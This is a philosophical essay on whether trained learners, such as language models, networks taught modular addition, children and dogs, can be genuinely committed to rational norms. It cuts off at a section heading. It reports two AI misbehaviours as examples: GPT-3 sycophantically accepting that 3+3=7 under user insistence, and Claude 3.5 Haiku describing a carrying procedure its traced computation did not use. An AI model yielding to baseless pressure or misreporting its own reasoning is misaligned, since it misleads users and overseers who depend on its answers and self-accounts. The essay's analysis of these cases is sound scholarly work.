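# General-purpose learning and genuine commitment to rational norms

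## Conforming to a norm and being committed to it

A norm of rationality is a standard for belief, inference or choice. Children, animals and computer systems can all learn to behave as such a standard requires through reward, prediction or practice alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this learning can produce a real commitment to the norm or only behaviour that matches it, however closely. Cognitive scientists have a related dispute about whether the mind needs parts that deal specifically with norms.

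In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, the philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026) contrasts two language models, GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4. Language models are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to answer as people want. When a user types "3 + 3 = ?", both models answer 6. If the user then says the answer is 7, GPT-3 agrees and apologises, while GPT-4 keeps its answer.

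The first answers do not distinguish the two models. A difference appears only when something pushes against the right answer, and even then it has several possible explanations. The second model may just have a stronger habit of printing 6 after that string of characters, or a habit of ignoring users, neither of which is commitment. Or it may be committed to the norms of arithmetic and evidence, which means that its relation to those norms would make answering "7" its own mistake.

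One norm of rationality is consistency, which forbids believing things that cannot all be true together. Another requires changing one's mind on good evidence and not on bad evidence. A third requires anyone who intends to achieve a goal to take the necessary steps or give up the goal. The arithmetic case involves the first two. A user saying "it's 7" without giving a reason is poor evidence, and a model that accepts it while still treating three and three as six has contradicted itself.

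Conformity is behaviour that matches a norm, for whatever reason. A parrot that squawks "six" at the right moment conforms. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break under a hammer. A commitment is a standing relation to a norm under which breaches are the agent's own errors, to acknowledge and correct. Someone can be committed to answering her letters and still have a drawer full of unanswered ones. Fleig-Goldstein points out that blame depends on agents being able to break norms they are committed to, since an agent can be held to account for breaking a norm only if it has broken it. A system with no commitment to a norm is incompetent when it breaks the norm and deserves no praise when it complies.

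### Three accounts of commitment

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, starts from an ambiguity in words like "desire". A person's desire to smoke may be an urge that comes over her or something she thinks she ought to do. She can have both, but they are different things. "Belief" is ambiguous in the same way. A belief that there is a table in the room may be a tendency to act as if there were one, or it may be a commitment, which obliges the believer to accept that running into the table would hurt.

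Dispositions and commitments differ in what failure shows about them. If a glass survives repeated blows under the conditions in which fragile things break, it was not fragile. But a person who means to check her sums and often doesn't has not thereby lost her commitment to checking them. Bilgrami requires that she be prepared to accept criticism for the lapse and try to do better, if necessary by cultivating the habits she lacks. She may not even know that she is failing. In his example, someone sincerely says that he believes he is healthy, while his behaviour shows constant anxiety about his health. The behaviour reveals dispositions that conflict with the commitment, but he keeps the commitment as long as he would accept criticism on becoming aware of them.

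This preparedness clearly cannot just be a disposition to acquire a disposition. Fleig-Goldstein, drawing on an earlier paper by Bilgrami, gives the example of a potential addict, who may be disposed to become disposed to scroll compulsively through social media without thinking she ought to. Bilgrami argues more generally that "having the commitment" cannot mean "having the dispositions", because anyone can sensibly ask, "I have all these dispositions, but ought I to act on them?" If the two meant the same, this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, which nobody who understands the words would seriously ask.

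Arguments of this kind have a familiar gap, since it can be sensible to question an identity that in fact holds, as people once could with water and H2O. Bilgrami replies that someone who denies such an identity is ignorant, not irrational, so the term she uses must carry a meaning beyond the thing it picks out. If his opponent explains that meaning by a further natural property, the same question arises about that property. Calvin Normore, who commented on the book alongside Bilgrami's summary, raised two doubts. He noted that "Cicero is not Octavian" makes sense without the names having any such extra meaning, and that even if a rule is not a disposition, following it might still essentially involve acting on one.

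Normore's second doubt matters for learners because training instils dispositions. Bilgrami's view is less strict than the slogan "commitments are not dispositions". In a note, he allows that a disposition to try to do better may help to characterise a commitment, and denies only that the commitment reduces to that disposition. A learner whose readiness to correct itself came from training may therefore still have commitments, unless that readiness is like the addict's, a tendency to change that has no bearing on what counts as a mistake.

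Other philosophers connect norms and minds differently. In *Normativism defended*, Wedgwood (2007) holds that having a concept at all requires a disposition to conform to basic rational requirements, and that irrationality results when something interferes with that disposition. Papineau (1999) holds that the most significant norms of judgement are prescriptions for reaching the truth, and that truth as an end is not inherently normative. The three disagree most sharply about a thinker who errs when nothing is interfering with her reasoning. Wedgwood would have to find an interference or doubt that she has the disposition. Papineau can say that she took a poor route to the truth, while Bilgrami would ask whether she would acknowledge the error as her own.

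Alan Millar's account, which he summarises in Pedrini, Millar and colleagues' *Symposium on Understanding People* (2007), concerns what a belief brings with it. Suppose someone believes that Tom is going to the party, and that if Tom goes, Sally will go. It is tempting to say that she ought to believe Sally will go. But perhaps her belief about Tom is crazy, and what she ought to do is drop it. Besides, any belief implies infinitely many propositions, and nobody can believe them all. Millar handles both problems with the notion of a verdict on a proposition, which may be belief, disbelief or suspension of both:

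To say that believing p and q commits a person to r means that she ought to avoid believing p and q while reaching any verdict on r other than belief.

She can meet the commitment by believing that Sally will go or by giving up one of the two premises. If the question of whether Sally will go never comes up, she can have no view on it without violating the commitment. Similarly, intending an end commits a person to whatever is in fact necessary for it. The review of *Understanding People* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this part of the view controversial because people acquire these commitments without agreeing to them. A person who comes to believe that Tangiers lies west of Gibraltar, for example, has not made a promise or taken up a practice.

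Millar has his own argument against dispositions. A person can observe her own irritability with detachment, curious about what it will make her do next, perhaps as material for a short story, even if doing so is foolish or unkind. She cannot take the same attitude to an intention she currently has. She may intend to buy her brother a present and doubt that she will manage it, but if she regards it as an open question whether the intention requires anything of her, it is hard to see how she still intends to buy one. Millar concludes that intentions, unlike character traits, are normative through and through.

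On this account, a learner that really has beliefs already has commitments, so the hard question is whether it has beliefs. Fleig-Goldstein thinks nobody will be able to settle this for artificial systems by looking inside them for the foreseeable future, so he wants behavioural signs of commitment instead.

Fleig-Goldstein also takes up Christine Korsgaard's notion of normative self-government, which is the ability to look at what inclines one to believe or do something, ask whether it is a good reason, and adjust the belief or action accordingly. In the example, the user's insistence on 7 inclines the model to accept that answer. A self-governing agent would ask whether the insistence is a good reason to accept it, but a model that gives way has let the insistence sway it without asking.

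### Four tests for a learner

These accounts suggest four tests, and a researcher can begin to apply them without first settling what goes on inside the learner.

Persistence under difficulty is the easiest sign of commitment to observe. A learner shows it by keeping to the norm when the problem gets longer, the reward disappears or somebody insists on a wrong answer. Fleig-Goldstein holds that commitments vary in strength, and that the conditions under which an agent finally gives way show how strong its commitment is. He also treats some persistence as necessary for commitment, which is hard to reconcile with Bilgrami's view that even frequent failure leaves a commitment intact. It is probably best to treat persistence as a measure of strength, and to count a learner who often lapses but always corrects the lapse as having some commitment. Persistence alone proves very little, since a pocket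 calculator also keeps giving the same answer however hard anyone argues with it.

The requirement of repair after error comes directly from Bilgrami's notion of preparedness. After noticing a lapse or hearing about it, the learner has to change something, and the change has to carry over to the next case of the same kind. An apology followed by the same mistake is not enough, and neither is a corrected answer to the one question someone complained about, since the learner may have memorised that answer.

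A stubborn learner can look committed, so we need to test whether it responds differently to good and bad reasons. The model that keeps its answer of 6 when a user flatly denies it should change that answer if she explains that she is working in base five, where three plus three is written as 11. This test is the closest to Korsgaard's account. It needs pairs of cases that differ as little as possible except in the quality of the reason. Otherwise, a learner could pass by responding to the user's tone or the length of the message.

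Answerability to others is another possible test of commitment. Millar describes flatmates who have never stated any rules. One says that he will shop for food. The others now expect food, and if none arrives and he has no reasonable excuse, they think some kind of censure is appropriate. An agent that can take part in such an arrangement gives excuses when it has them and admits fault when it has none. Normore's comments complicate this. He thinks that he has some commitments he never undertook, such as those to his family, and others that he undertook but does not acknowledge. If he is right, people may properly hold an agent to a norm even if it shows no readiness to be held to it. Answerability therefore depends partly on the people around the learner. It is also hard to test in a dog or a very young child, who cannot offer an excuse.

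### General-purpose learning and specialised machinery

None of the tests refers to the machinery that made the learner as it is, which may be general-purpose or specialised. General-purpose learning uses a method that works the same way on any subject matter. Reinforcement learning, for example, changes behaviour according to the reward or punishment that follows it. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, and Bayesian inference revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Specialised machinery is a mental mechanism dedicated to one subject matter, with its own inputs and procedures.

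Cognitive scientists call such a mechanism "domain specific", a term that Margolis and Laurence (2023) try to clarify in *Making sense of domain specificity*. They propose that a domain is a subject matter as the mind construes it, so a mechanism for three-sided figures and a mechanism for three-angled figures have different domains, although they cover exactly the same figures. A mechanism can be specific to a domain in the input it accepts, the way it processes that input, or the output it delivers, and any one of these is enough. The language faculty that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed is specific in all three ways. It takes in words and sentences, fits them to a few built-in options (such as whether the verb comes before or after its object), and produces only a grammar.

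The size of a mechanism's domain does not determine whether it is general-purpose. A mechanism for the natural numbers covers infinitely many things but is still specialised, because it treats them all as one subject. A general-purpose mechanism handles many subjects and treats each as different from the others.

Logic is a less obvious case, but an important one for norms of rationality. Modus ponens is the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". A mechanism that only applied this rule would be very narrow, yet it would work equally well on physics, cookery or gossip. Margolis and Laurence call such a mechanism functionally specific, because it performs one operation, and domain general, because it can perform that operation on any subject. So "machinery specialised for norms" can mean either a mechanism that has norms as its subject matter and learns what people permit and forbid,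 or a mechanism that carries out one rational operation wherever it applies. Evidence for the first does little to support the second, because a creature might learn its neighbours' rules very quickly and still reason badly.

"Specialised" is also easy to confuse with "inherited". Margolis and Laurence count chess expertise as specific to a domain if a dedicated mechanism underlies it, even though the expertise takes years of exposure to the game to acquire. Whether there is such a mechanism is a question for psychologists. A general-purpose learning mechanism can also be innate. Rationalists and empiricists agree that learning requires some innate equipment, but disagree about how much of it is specialised.

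A mechanism can also be specialised without being encapsulated, the psychologists' term for a process that the person's other knowledge cannot affect. The usual example of encapsulation is the pair of equal lines with arrowheads at their ends that still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Margolis and Laurence report Peter Carruthers's distinction between the input that switches a mechanism on and the further information it may use once it is running. A mechanism that only norms switched on might still use everything the person knew about the people involved. This matters for commitment because an encapsulated mechanism could keep someone following a norm through any amount of difficulty but would do badly on the test of reasons.

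### Status and machinery

One question is whether the learner's relation to the norm amounts to a commitment. A second is what machinery produced the behaviour, and whether any of it was specialised.

A chess program may contain a component that only checks whether moves are legal. This component is specialised for a set of rules and perfectly reliable. If a programming mistake made it let a rook move diagonally, the program would keep playing, and the error would be the programmer's. The component's existence therefore does not show that the program is committed to the rules of chess.

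A person can be committed to a norm whether or not she has a dedicated mental mechanism for following it. A bookkeeper who learned double entry in her thirties is an example. When her columns don't balance, she looks for the mistake, and she takes an auditor's criticism seriously if it is sound and disputes it if it isn't. She is clearly committed to the norms of bookkeeping, yet nobody supposes that evolution gave her a faculty for it. Practice may have built a dedicated mechanism in her, as it may in chess players, or she may rely on general intelligence and care. Learning which is true would give her employer no reason to think her less committed.

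## A learner taught to add

Before the bookkeeper could balance a column, she had to learn to add. Addition is a good first case because nobody disputes the answers, so any doubt about whether a learner is committed to the norm cannot come from disagreement about what the norm requires.

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At "+1" the pupil writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" he writes every other number. He does the exercises and passes tests up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she tells him to look at what he has done, he says that he went on in the same way.

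Repeating the old examples will not help, because the pupil got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order to add 2 as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". In the same way, someone might naturally respond to a pointing hand by looking in the direction from fingertip to wrist.

The teacher will want to reply that she meant him to write 1002. But she probably never thought about that step, and she certainly didn't think about writing 100036 after 100034. She may say that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. As Ginsborg (2020) points out in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the same problem then arises for "every number", since she might have meant every number up to 1000.

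### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke built an argument on this example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and he aimed it at people who add perfectly well. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because in the past she used "+" for a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

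x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. But "125" is the right thing to write only if she was using "+" for addition, and he asks what made it true that she was. He lets her recall perfectly everything she has ever done or thought. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant something else "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about her should make it false.

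Her training does not supply one. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's observation that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function. Any finite list of sums contains a largest number. For any N above that number and any answer k, there is a function that equals x + y when both numbers are below N and equals k otherwise. This function fits every sum on the list. There are infinitely many choices of N and k, so infinitely many functions fit the training as well as addition does. More practice eliminates the functions that diverge from addition early but leaves infinitely many that diverge later.

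A general instruction is open to the same doubt as a list of examples, though it looks more promising. Perhaps she learned to add by counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. But she learned the word "count" from finitely many examples too. She may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction she offers to explain "count" will contain words that the sceptic can treat in the same way.

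### What dispositions leave out

The obvious reply is that she was disposed to answer 125. Nobody asked her for 68 + 57 last year, but if someone had, she would have said 125. This reply will appeal to anyone who thinks of learning as shaping dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses its difficulties.

One problem is that the learner's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a function that matches addition on every sum she could attempt, but differs from it on the rest, fits all her dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to occasions that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri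 and still be the same sort of thing, whereas adding numbers of that size might take a brain as big as the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not make her a potential world champion now. Kripke worried that nobody has any idea what a person with such a brain would do, since she might go mad or start to quadd.

Errors are a more serious difficulty for an account of commitment. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith means by "+" whatever function she is disposed to compute, then she means the function that adds each column without carrying, and 28 is its correct value. On this account, she has made no mistake to acknowledge or correct.

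Jared Warren tries to account for errors by specifying normal conditions. On his proposal, a person means addition if, when she is clear-headed, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the proportion of wrong answers tends to zero as she answers more questions. A drunken slip then counts as an error. But Smith is sober, well rested and entirely consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more general objection. Someone who meant a different function, but kept mistakenly giving sums, would also satisfy Warren's condition. The only obvious way to exclude her is to say that she doesn't mean addition, which is what needed explaining.

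Kripke thought the trouble went deeper than these cases, because a person's dispositions concern how she will answer, while the fact that she means addition concerns how she should answer. Philosophers such as Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi deny that meaning is normative in this strong sense. They can accept that "green" applies correctly only to green things without holding that its meaning obliges anyone to apply it that way. But they still need to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and Smith shows how hard it is to do even that with dispositions alone.

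David Lewis looked outside the learner for what makes her mean addition. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. Nothing in the learner amounts to an intention to do something different, so she intends addition. This works only if addition really is a more natural function than quaddition, and not merely one that people find natural. Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness devised for properties in the laws of physics will cover mathematical functions. Lewis's answer also gives the learner very little role, because the structure of reality would settle what Wittgenstein's pupil meant, whatever the pupil said about it.

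### Rules all the way down

Accepting a rule is more than having certain habits, and it may partly explain why the learner is committed. A short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows why it cannot be the full explanation.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple proof. The Tortoise grants A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he does not grant Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, then asks why he must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, they are still adding premises.

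Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as one more thing to believe. The Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion, however many premises he accepts. Similarly, someone who could recite the rules of addition perfectly would still have to apply them to each new sum.

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes two ways of misunderstanding norms. The first, which he calls regulism, holds that being bound by a norm always means following an explicit rule. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so applying it correctly would require another rule, and so on without end. The second, regularism, identifies a norm with a regularity in behaviour. This avoids the regress, but every finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. The pupil who writes 1004 has broken one pattern and kept to another, and his behaviour alone does not determine which he should have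 followed.

Asked how he knows how to continue a pattern, Wittgenstein replies that his reasons will soon give out, "and then I shall act, without reasons." He also holds that there must be a way of grasping a rule that does not consist in interpreting it. Crispin Wright goes further and holds that in the most basic cases nothing really guides people. This removes one quick argument against trained learners, that they cannot give a reason for every step, because nobody else can either.

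It does not follow that training is enough. Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that he goes by a signpost because someone trained him to react to it in a certain way. He replies that this explains how he came to go by the sign but not what going by it consists in. He adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. In Kripke's version, other people can say that the learner means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they can recognize a deviation because it departs from what the community does.

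### Behaviour that occurs because of a norm

Wilfrid Sellars discussed the regress as a problem about learning a first language. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would have to understand the rules first, and would need another language to do so. A learner could conform to the rules without understanding them, but could also do so by luck.

Sellars's solution was pattern-governed behaviour. In a 1974 passage that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened tendencies that fit the pattern and extinguished those that do not. The learner need not intend the pattern. Suppose a teacher praises a child for answering 125 and frowns when she answers 5. The child may have no concept of addition yet, but she gives correct sums because the teacher rewarded them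 for being correct. The norm therefore helps explain what she does, although at this stage only the teacher has it in mind.

Sellars also distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, although it does not act for reasons. People can therefore criticise a clock that fails to strike, in a way that nobody would criticise falling chalk or dissolving salt. Similarly, when a child starts learning to add, her answers ought to be sums, and others can criticise them when they are not, even before she is able to aim at giving sums.

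Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what the rule-governed moves are. The objection also applies to adding. The child's move might be producing the sound "a hundred and twenty-five", which a parrot could learn to do, or it might be judging that the sum is 125. Reinforcement acts directly on the sound, and part of the dispute is whether it also produces a judgement.

Even without this objection, pattern-governed behaviour is not enough for commitment. When a clock strikes thirteen, it has malfunctioned, but the clockmaker has to notice and repair the fault. A child who has only learned to give answers depends on her teacher in the same way. Her mistakes are real, because the norm that shaped her answers is also a standard for judging them, but she does not yet treat the mistakes as her own. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars and John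 Haugeland, adds that genuine rule-following takes resilience and has a social dimension. Neither the clock nor the beginner needs resilience, because someone else maintains the standard.

Sellars thought that mature speakers grasp rules of action, and so can do for themselves what their teachers once did for them. The child starts checking her sums, says "no, that's wrong" and tries again. A teacher can train this too, with the same praise and frowns, and Bilgrami would ask whether the result is more than a disposition to acquire dispositions. It seems to be more, since the child, unlike the potential addict, changes what she does to correct a mistake. It is hard to say what an ordinary adult has beyond this, apart from more practice.

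Wittgenstein's pupil is a harder case because he also cares about getting it right. When the teacher complains, the pupil asks whether his continuation isn't correct and says he thought he was meant to do it that way. Ginsborg argues that he goes wrong in a more basic sense than breaking a rule, because he fails to go on from what he did before. Children copy and continue numerals before anyone has taught them what "+1" means, so they cannot be applying its meaning. On her view, meaning something by a sign requires both a disposition to use it in certain ways and a sense that those uses are appropriate.

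According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may not answer the sceptic, because a pattern of uses that seem appropriate also fits many interpretations. The pupil finds 1004 appropriate, which is some evidence that he is committed to a rule but does not determine which rule. Whether a learner is committed to a rule is a separate question from which rule it is committed to, and looking inside the learner might help more with the second question than with the first.

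### Networks that learn addition

Kripke considered whether a person might mean addition by being a kind of adding machine. But an actual machine is finite and can break. Wittgenstein had noticed that people talk about a machine's future movements as if they were already inside it, forgetting that the parts could bend or melt. Researchers can now test a version of this idea by training a neural network on sums and then examining how it computes them.

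In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

At first the learner memorised the pairs in its training data. It answered those correctly but did badly on the rest, through thousands of further passes over the same data. Then its performance on the unseen pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

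Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had ended up with. It represents each number as an angle, or more exactly as the sine and cosine of that angle, for a handful of different frequencies. For a frequency w it can then combine two numbers a and b with a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Together with the matching identity for sines, this gives the position reached by turning through the first angle and then the second. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer. Near misses also score well at any single frequency, but adding the scores over several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. When the researchers removed the frequencies the network relied on, its performance collapsed.

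The general method had been developing gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising. The sudden improvement came when the network lost the memorised answers. The training procedure included weight decay, which constantly pushes the network's internal numbers to be smaller, and the general method could produce the right answers with smaller numbers than memorising needed. Nothing in this procedure was specific to arithmetic.

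Early in training, the network was an example of Kripke's problem because its answers matched addition on every pair it had been trained on but departed from it elsewhere. Training also favored economical solutions, and this preference then led the network to addition. The preference resembles Lewis's appeal to naturalness, although here it was an ordinary causal fact about the training. The network's modular addition task has only 12,769 cases, so anyone can check them all, and the finitude problem does not arise as it does for people adding whole numbers.

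Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds two numbers. They built a replacement for parts of the model from units that are easier to interpret, followed how each unit influenced later ones, and tested their conclusions by intervening on the model itself. When asked for 36 + 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The unit for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that were not written as sums, such as journal references in which the year depended on the volume number.

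When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure when they traced the model's computation. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and learned the explanations from people who do carry the 1.

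Wittgenstein separates the causes of following a rule from the justification for following it in a particular way. The model's description is false as an account of causes, but it is a good justification of 95, and a teacher would accept it from a pupil. Wittgenstein also mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and he leaves open whether they calculate. Still, the mismatch between the model's description and its actual method weakens its explanations as evidence of commitment. If the reasons it gives play no part in producing its answers, criticising them may change what it says about its method without changing how it adds. Testing how well a model sticks to a sum when a user disputes it would require separate experiments.

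### Dedicated circuits and the source of error

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring a complete account of what a system does from how it was trained. A model trained to predict text may do so using a circuit, a part of the network that is causally responsible for one kind of behaviour. They report circuits in language models that make verbs agree with their subjects, and circuits in small transformers that track which value belongs to which variable. Modular addition is therefore one of several examples of how general-purpose training can build specialised mechanisms in a network, as practice may in a chess player.

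Tracing such a circuit can help a lot to determine which function the network computes, but it does not show what would make a deviation an error. Suppose the modular network had learned the trigonometric method but always gave 5 for one pair. A complete description of its weights would include whatever produced the 5, but nothing in it would show that the 5 was an error. The network would compute addition with one exception, much as Smith computes addition without carrying.

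Millière and Buckner look for the missing standard of correctness in the history of selection. A frog's neural state may respond to flies and sometimes to bees. If evolution selected the state for detecting flies, that is its function, and responding to a bee is a mistake. Training can give a network's internal states functions in the same way. They also describe a test. When a model wrongly puts a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether its internal state encodes "plural", change that state to "singular" and see whether the model then produces the correct verb. If it does, this is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that the test only works once some theory has supplied the standard of correctness.

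The sceptic can also question the training history. Nanda's training selected for correct answers on 30 per cent of the pairs, which the network already gave when it had only memorised them. Weight decay then favoured addition. If something like quaddition had been the most economical solution, the same training would have selected it, and the researchers would have called the result a failure to learn because they wanted addition. Selection can explain how a network acquires a function, but here the standard for its errors seems to belong to the people who trained it, as it does for the clock. The network cannot notice a wrong answer or do anything that would count as trying again.

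### Buckner's middle position

The argument from quus resembles the poverty of the stimulus argument in linguistics, which Chomsky's followers use to show that children need innate knowledge of grammar. The sentences that children hear fit many grammars, and Millière and Buckner explain that, on this argument, the correct one is no simpler or more natural than its rivals. A general-purpose learner would then have no reliable way to choose the correct grammar, yet children do choose it. Someone could argue in the same way that children need an innate grasp of number, or of norms, to learn plus rather than quus.

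The opposite extreme is the blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the idea, writes cognition as f(a, r, k, e), a function of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience. On his account, an empiricist sets r and k to zero, makes a as small as possible and leaves the rest to experience. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) replies that hardly any influential empiricist has believed this. Even the strictest behaviourists assumed innate needs, senses, reflexes and biases of attention, without which no learning could begin.

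Buckner defends a moderate empiricism that rejects innate concepts and innate theories of particular subjects but gives the learner much innate structure, organised into general-purpose faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. Each faculty is, in Margolis and Laurence's terms, functionally specific and domain general. Memory, for example, does the same job for sums and for faces. Buckner hopes to turn the old dispute into an experiment. Some engineers would build abstract knowledge into their systems, others would build in only general capacities for acquiring it, and both kinds of system would attempt the same tasks.

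The modular network gives his side a small piece of evidence. It learned addition with no prior knowledge of numbers, helped by a useful architecture and a bias towards economy. But it trained thousands of times on nearly a third of all the sums in its small arithmetic, whereas a child meets a vanishingly small share of the whole numbers. The result shows that general learning can sometimes find the right function from incomplete examples, but not that children learn that way.

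If Buckner is right about the faculties, they might also provide much of what the network lacks. A child who rechecks her sum has to remember her first answer, attend to the columns again and notice if the two results differ. None of these abilities is specific to arithmetic or to norms.

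## Dogs trained by reward and punishment

Dogs have memory and attention too, and owners shape their behaviour with praise and frowns, much as the teacher shapes the child's. An owner who wants her dog to leave the sausages on the kitchen table alone gives it a biscuit when it does and scolds it when it doesn't. Eventually the dog behaves as the rule "don't take food from the table" requires, although nobody could have explained the rule to it. The rule is a household convention, not a norm of rationality, but it makes a simple test case because few people doubt that reward and punishment largely explain the dog's behaviour.

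### How reward changes behaviour

A short formula describes the basic step in reinforcement learning. The learner has an estimate, V, of how much reward an action brings in a given situation. After acting, it compares the reward it got, r, with that estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

The difference between r and the old V is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1 and determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. The learner then tends to choose the action with the highest estimate.

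Suppose α is 0.5, and a dog in the kitchen with its owner expects 4 units of reward from taking a sausage and 0 from leaving it. On the first trial it takes the sausage. The owner snatches it back and shouts, which is worth −6 to the dog. The prediction error is −6 − 4 = −10, so the estimate for taking falls by 5, from 4 to −1. Leaving the sausage now has the higher estimate. On the second trial the dog leaves it and gets a biscuit worth 2. The error is 2 − 0 = 2, so the estimate for leaving rises from 0 to 1.

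Nothing in this calculation represents the sausage as forbidden. The estimates also apply only to the kitchen with the owner in it. If she has never caught the dog while she was out of the room, its estimates for the empty kitchen may still be 4 and 0, and it will take the sausage when she leaves.

The formula works the same way for sausages, lever presses or chess moves, so it is general-purpose. Dogs are more specialised. As Fleig-Goldstein points out, people have bred some dogs to be sensitive to human cues and eager to please, which makes praise and scolding unusually effective on them. But this sensitivity and eagerness are specialisations for dealing with people, and they would help an owner teach a pointless trick as much as a household rule.

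### Forbidden food with nobody watching

Schwab and Huber (2006), in *Obey or Not Obey?*, tested 16 dogs in their owners' living rooms. The owner told the dog to lie down and then, for one minute, watched it, read a book, watched television, sat with her back to it or left the room. In a third of the trials, she also put the dog's favourite food on the floor 1.5 metres away. When there was food, the dogs stayed down for the whole minute in about 41 per cent of trials, and they disobeyed more often when the owner had left than when she was watching. Without food, they got up sooner when she turned her back or left. In trials where a dog ate the food, it got up sooner when the owner was reading or watching television than when she was looking at it.

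Schwab and Huber started with 41 dogs and dropped 13 that did not take the food when left alone with it for a minute. This was reasonable because they were studying attention and needed dogs that sometimes disobey, but researchers studying commitment would need to keep those 13. Some of them may have been too anxious or too lazy to move, and one trial proves little about any of them. Still, the published results probably understate how obedient the original sample was when left alone.

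The owners in this experiment had told their dogs to lie down but had not forbidden the food. In an earlier experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, a stranger did forbid it. The 12 dogs took less food when she watched them than when she left, turned her back, closed her eyes or played a computer game.

Juliane Kaminski and colleagues varied the lighting instead. National Geographic (2013) reports that their 84 dogs were four times as likely to steal forbidden food in a dark room as in a lit one. Lighting the food affected the dogs' behavior but lighting the person did not, so the dogs were not simply avoiding food when they could see somebody. They also did not just dislike taking food from a lit spot, because they approached lit food faster when alone. Kaminski's team suggested that dogs may take into account whether the person can see the food.

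Another experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues put forbidden food in a tunnel, so that a dog reaching in with its paw could not see the experimenter. The dogs took account of what she could hear, but did not hide their approach when she could see them and they could not see her. According to Scientific American's *Who's Better at Sneaking Around*, the researchers thought that dogs probably judge what a person can see and hear by what they themselves can perceive.

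Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, tested dogs with the person absent. Each dog first explored a room with two feeding places, only one of which had a view of a woman chopping carrots. She also showed the dog two plates of sausage and told it not to take any. During the test, a loudspeaker replaced the woman and played the sound of chopping to one group of dogs and street noise to another. Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate that had been out of her sight, compared with 20 of the 37 that heard street noise, which is about what chance would produce. That plate was the nearer one to the sound, so the dogs that heard chopping were not simply keeping away from where she seemed to be. They might have gone towards the sound because they associated chopping with food, but the researchers think this unlikely, since most dogs eat food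 that needs little preparation.

Huber and colleagues could not determine whether the dogs had worked out what the woman could see or had learned that people interfere in places where the dog can see them. The answer makes little difference to the question of commitment. Dogs that heard chopping chose a different plate from the other group, but they did not take noticeably longer to approach it. They seem to have treated the prohibition mainly as a clue to what the woman would do.

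### The guilty look

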